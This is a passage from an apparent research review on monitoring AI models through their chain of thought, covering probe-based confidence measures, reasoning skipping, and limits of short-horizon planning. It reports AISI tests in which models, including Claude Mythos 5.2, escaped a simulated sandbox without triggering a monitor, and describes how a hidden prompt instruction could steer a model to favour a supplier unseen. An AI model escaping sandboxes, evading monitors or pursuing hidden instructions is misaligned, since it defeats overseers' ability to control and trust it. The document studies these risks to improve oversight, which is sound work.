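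In another AISI test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all escapes that required the most complex actions, so the difficulty of a task can help a monitor even when it can't read the model's reasoning.

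AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that these trends will reverse by themselves. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's statement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Wang and colleagues also expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

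### Judging confidence and skipping unnecessary reasoning

Xu and colleagues tried to apply the short horizon in practice. They suggest that a few important positions determine whether a chain of thought is reliable, since most of its tokens are routine. They compare the chain to a wooden barrel, which holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. Averaging a model's confidence over thousands of tokens would hide the weak positions.

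To test this on their 7B model, they averaged the entropy of the Tele-Lens prediction for the final answer over the five positions where it was lowest, and used the result to predict whether the answer was correct. This entropy is low when the probe strongly favours one answer. The table compares the AUC of this predictor with that of self-certainty, the best of three standard measures. Self-certainty averages over every token how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform.

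| Measure | GSM8K | Zebra | MMLU | GPQA | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty, all tokens | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Tele-Lens, 5 tokens | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Tele-Lens, 50 tokens | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

The improvement is substantial, but it doesn't support the barrel comparison. The method selects the positions with the lowest entropy, where the probe is most confident, so it picks the longest staves rather than the shortest. These positions also tend to come near the end of the reasoning, when the model is about to state its answer, so the score may mostly measure the model's confidence in that answer. The probability the model assigns to its answer token would be a better baseline than an average over the whole text.

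A second experiment fits the idea better. For Qwen3-32B, Xu and colleagues used no probe and averaged over the 100 most uncertain tokens, out of more than 7,000 in a typical chain. The average AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.78 for a measure based on perplexity and from 0.72 to 0.75 for one based on entropy, but the entropy measure's AUC on MATH fell from 0.92 to 0.70. Both experiments compare answers to different problems, so the scores may partly reflect which problems are hard.

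The other application skips reasoning that the model doesn't need. The model writes five tokens of reasoning while the probe predicts the final answer at each one. If the entropy of the probe's prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls below a threshold at any of them, the model stops reasoning and answers directly.

| Model and threshold | CSQA skipped | MMLU skipped | Average skipped, all tasks | Change in average accuracy (points) |
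|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.1 | 16.2% | 12.4% | 2.8% | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0.2 | 28.8% | 20.2% | 6.2% | −0.37 |
| 7B model, 0.1 | 40.2% | 30.4% | 13.3% | −0.47 |
| 7B model, 0.2 | 65.0% | 45.0% | 21.6% | −1.42 |

The loss of 0.03 points looks negligible partly because Qwen3-32B still reasoned on 97.2% of questions. Dividing each threshold's loss by the share of questions on which the model skipped reasoning gives a loss of about one point of accuracy on those questions at the stricter threshold and six at the looser one. With 500 test questions per task, the model would have skipped reasoning on about 170 questions in total at the stricter threshold and lost about two correct answers.

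The probe selected suitable questions. Judging by the model's accuracy with and without reasoning, skipping reasoning on the same shares of CSQA, MMLU and GPQA questions at random would have lowered average accuracy by about 0.2 points. But a text-only baseline might select questions just as well. The savings are also small because the skipped reasoning comes mainly from tasks where reasoning is short. Responses on CSQA average about 2,100 characters, compared with 10,600 across all tasks, so the stricter threshold probably saves only about 1% of the text.

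### What a short horizon leaves open

A model that plans its words and answers only a short way ahead can still have lasting goals. Suppose a user asks a model to compare suppliers, and a hidden instruction tells it to favour one. The model can tilt each sentence towards that supplier without representing the last sentence when it writes the first, because the instruction remains in the prompt, where every later position can attend to it. A tendency learned in training can also last, because it is stored in the weights, which are used to compute every token. In Yap's steering experiment, steering only the prompt changed how many tool calls an agent made afterwards, which shows that an early influence can last. Finding such a goal would require a probe for the goal itself, since a failure to predict distant words is little evidence about whether the goal exists.

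A model may also represent a coarse intention long before it has the details. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits of information, but deciding whether to call a tool takes only one. The tool-call studies are the best evidence for early intentions, although cues in the prompt could explain much of the probes' success. The evidence that models plan response length early is weaker still. Even so, one-bit decisions, such as whether to carry out a task honestly, may matter most for monitoring.

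Models can also write their plans in the text. In one Cycle problem, the 7B model began by writing "I will trace the directed edges starting from v_815" and then followed the path for 31 steps. Qwen3-32B wrote that it would go through a string of digits one by one. Later positions can attend to these sentences, so no single hidden state has to contain the whole sequence of steps. With the plan in the text, the model can follow one much longer than the horizon of any single state. A monitor can read such a plan, although it may be incomplete.

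Finally, the information may be spread over several positions or stored in a form the probe can't read. There is good evidence for spreading. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, a probe that combined many positions did far better than one that read a single position. There is less evidence so far for nonlinear storage. Tele-Lens already includes a nonlinear step, and Han and colleagues' larger probes memorised their training examples without doing better on new ones.

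Qwen3-32B's accuracy on Parity and Cycle is near chance when it answers directly, even though it can then combine every position and use all its nonlinear layers. The probe is therefore unlikely to have missed a usable answer on these tasks. This argument doesn't extend to GSM8K, where direct accuracy is well above chance and Tele-Lens may have missed some early answers. It also doesn't apply to the eight-token limit that Ma and Rui found on ordinary text, because they used linear probes on single states.

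### From open models to those of late 2026

Most of the probing and steering studies used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The main exceptions are *Reasoning Theater*, which included two large models, and a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. On some tasks, both found early information about later words or answers. Larger open models also chose "an" to fit a later noun more often than smaller ones did, and probes predicted their MMLU answers more accurately early on. So it would be a mistake to apply a horizon measured on Qwen3-32B to GPT-6 Astra. Astra may be able to solve some competition problems without written steps, as Qwen3-32B can with common-sense questions. Its written reasoning on those problems would then be weaker evidence of how it found the answer.

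The contrast between easy and hard problems should carry over to new models better than the exact boundary. To find the boundary for a new model, researchers could give it Parity and Cycle problems of increasing length, with and without written reasoning. The length at which accuracy without written reasoning falls to chance would measure the model's single-pass ability in steps, which is closer to what the theory describes than the minutes a student would need. This test requires only a way to turn the reasoning off. Testing whether the answer appears early in the hidden states requires access to the model's weights, so for closed models the developers would have to run the probes or let outsiders do so.

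Sheffield and colleagues also want developers to report the serial depth of their models. Developers can calculate serial depth before training, and ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning don't change it. Reporting it would reveal a new architecture that allows much longer unwritten reasoning. But it wouldn't reveal a model that has learned to do more with the same depth, and AISI's measurements suggest that such learning has been fast. It also wouldn't show how well a model controls what it writes. Wang and colleagues found that this control can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models.
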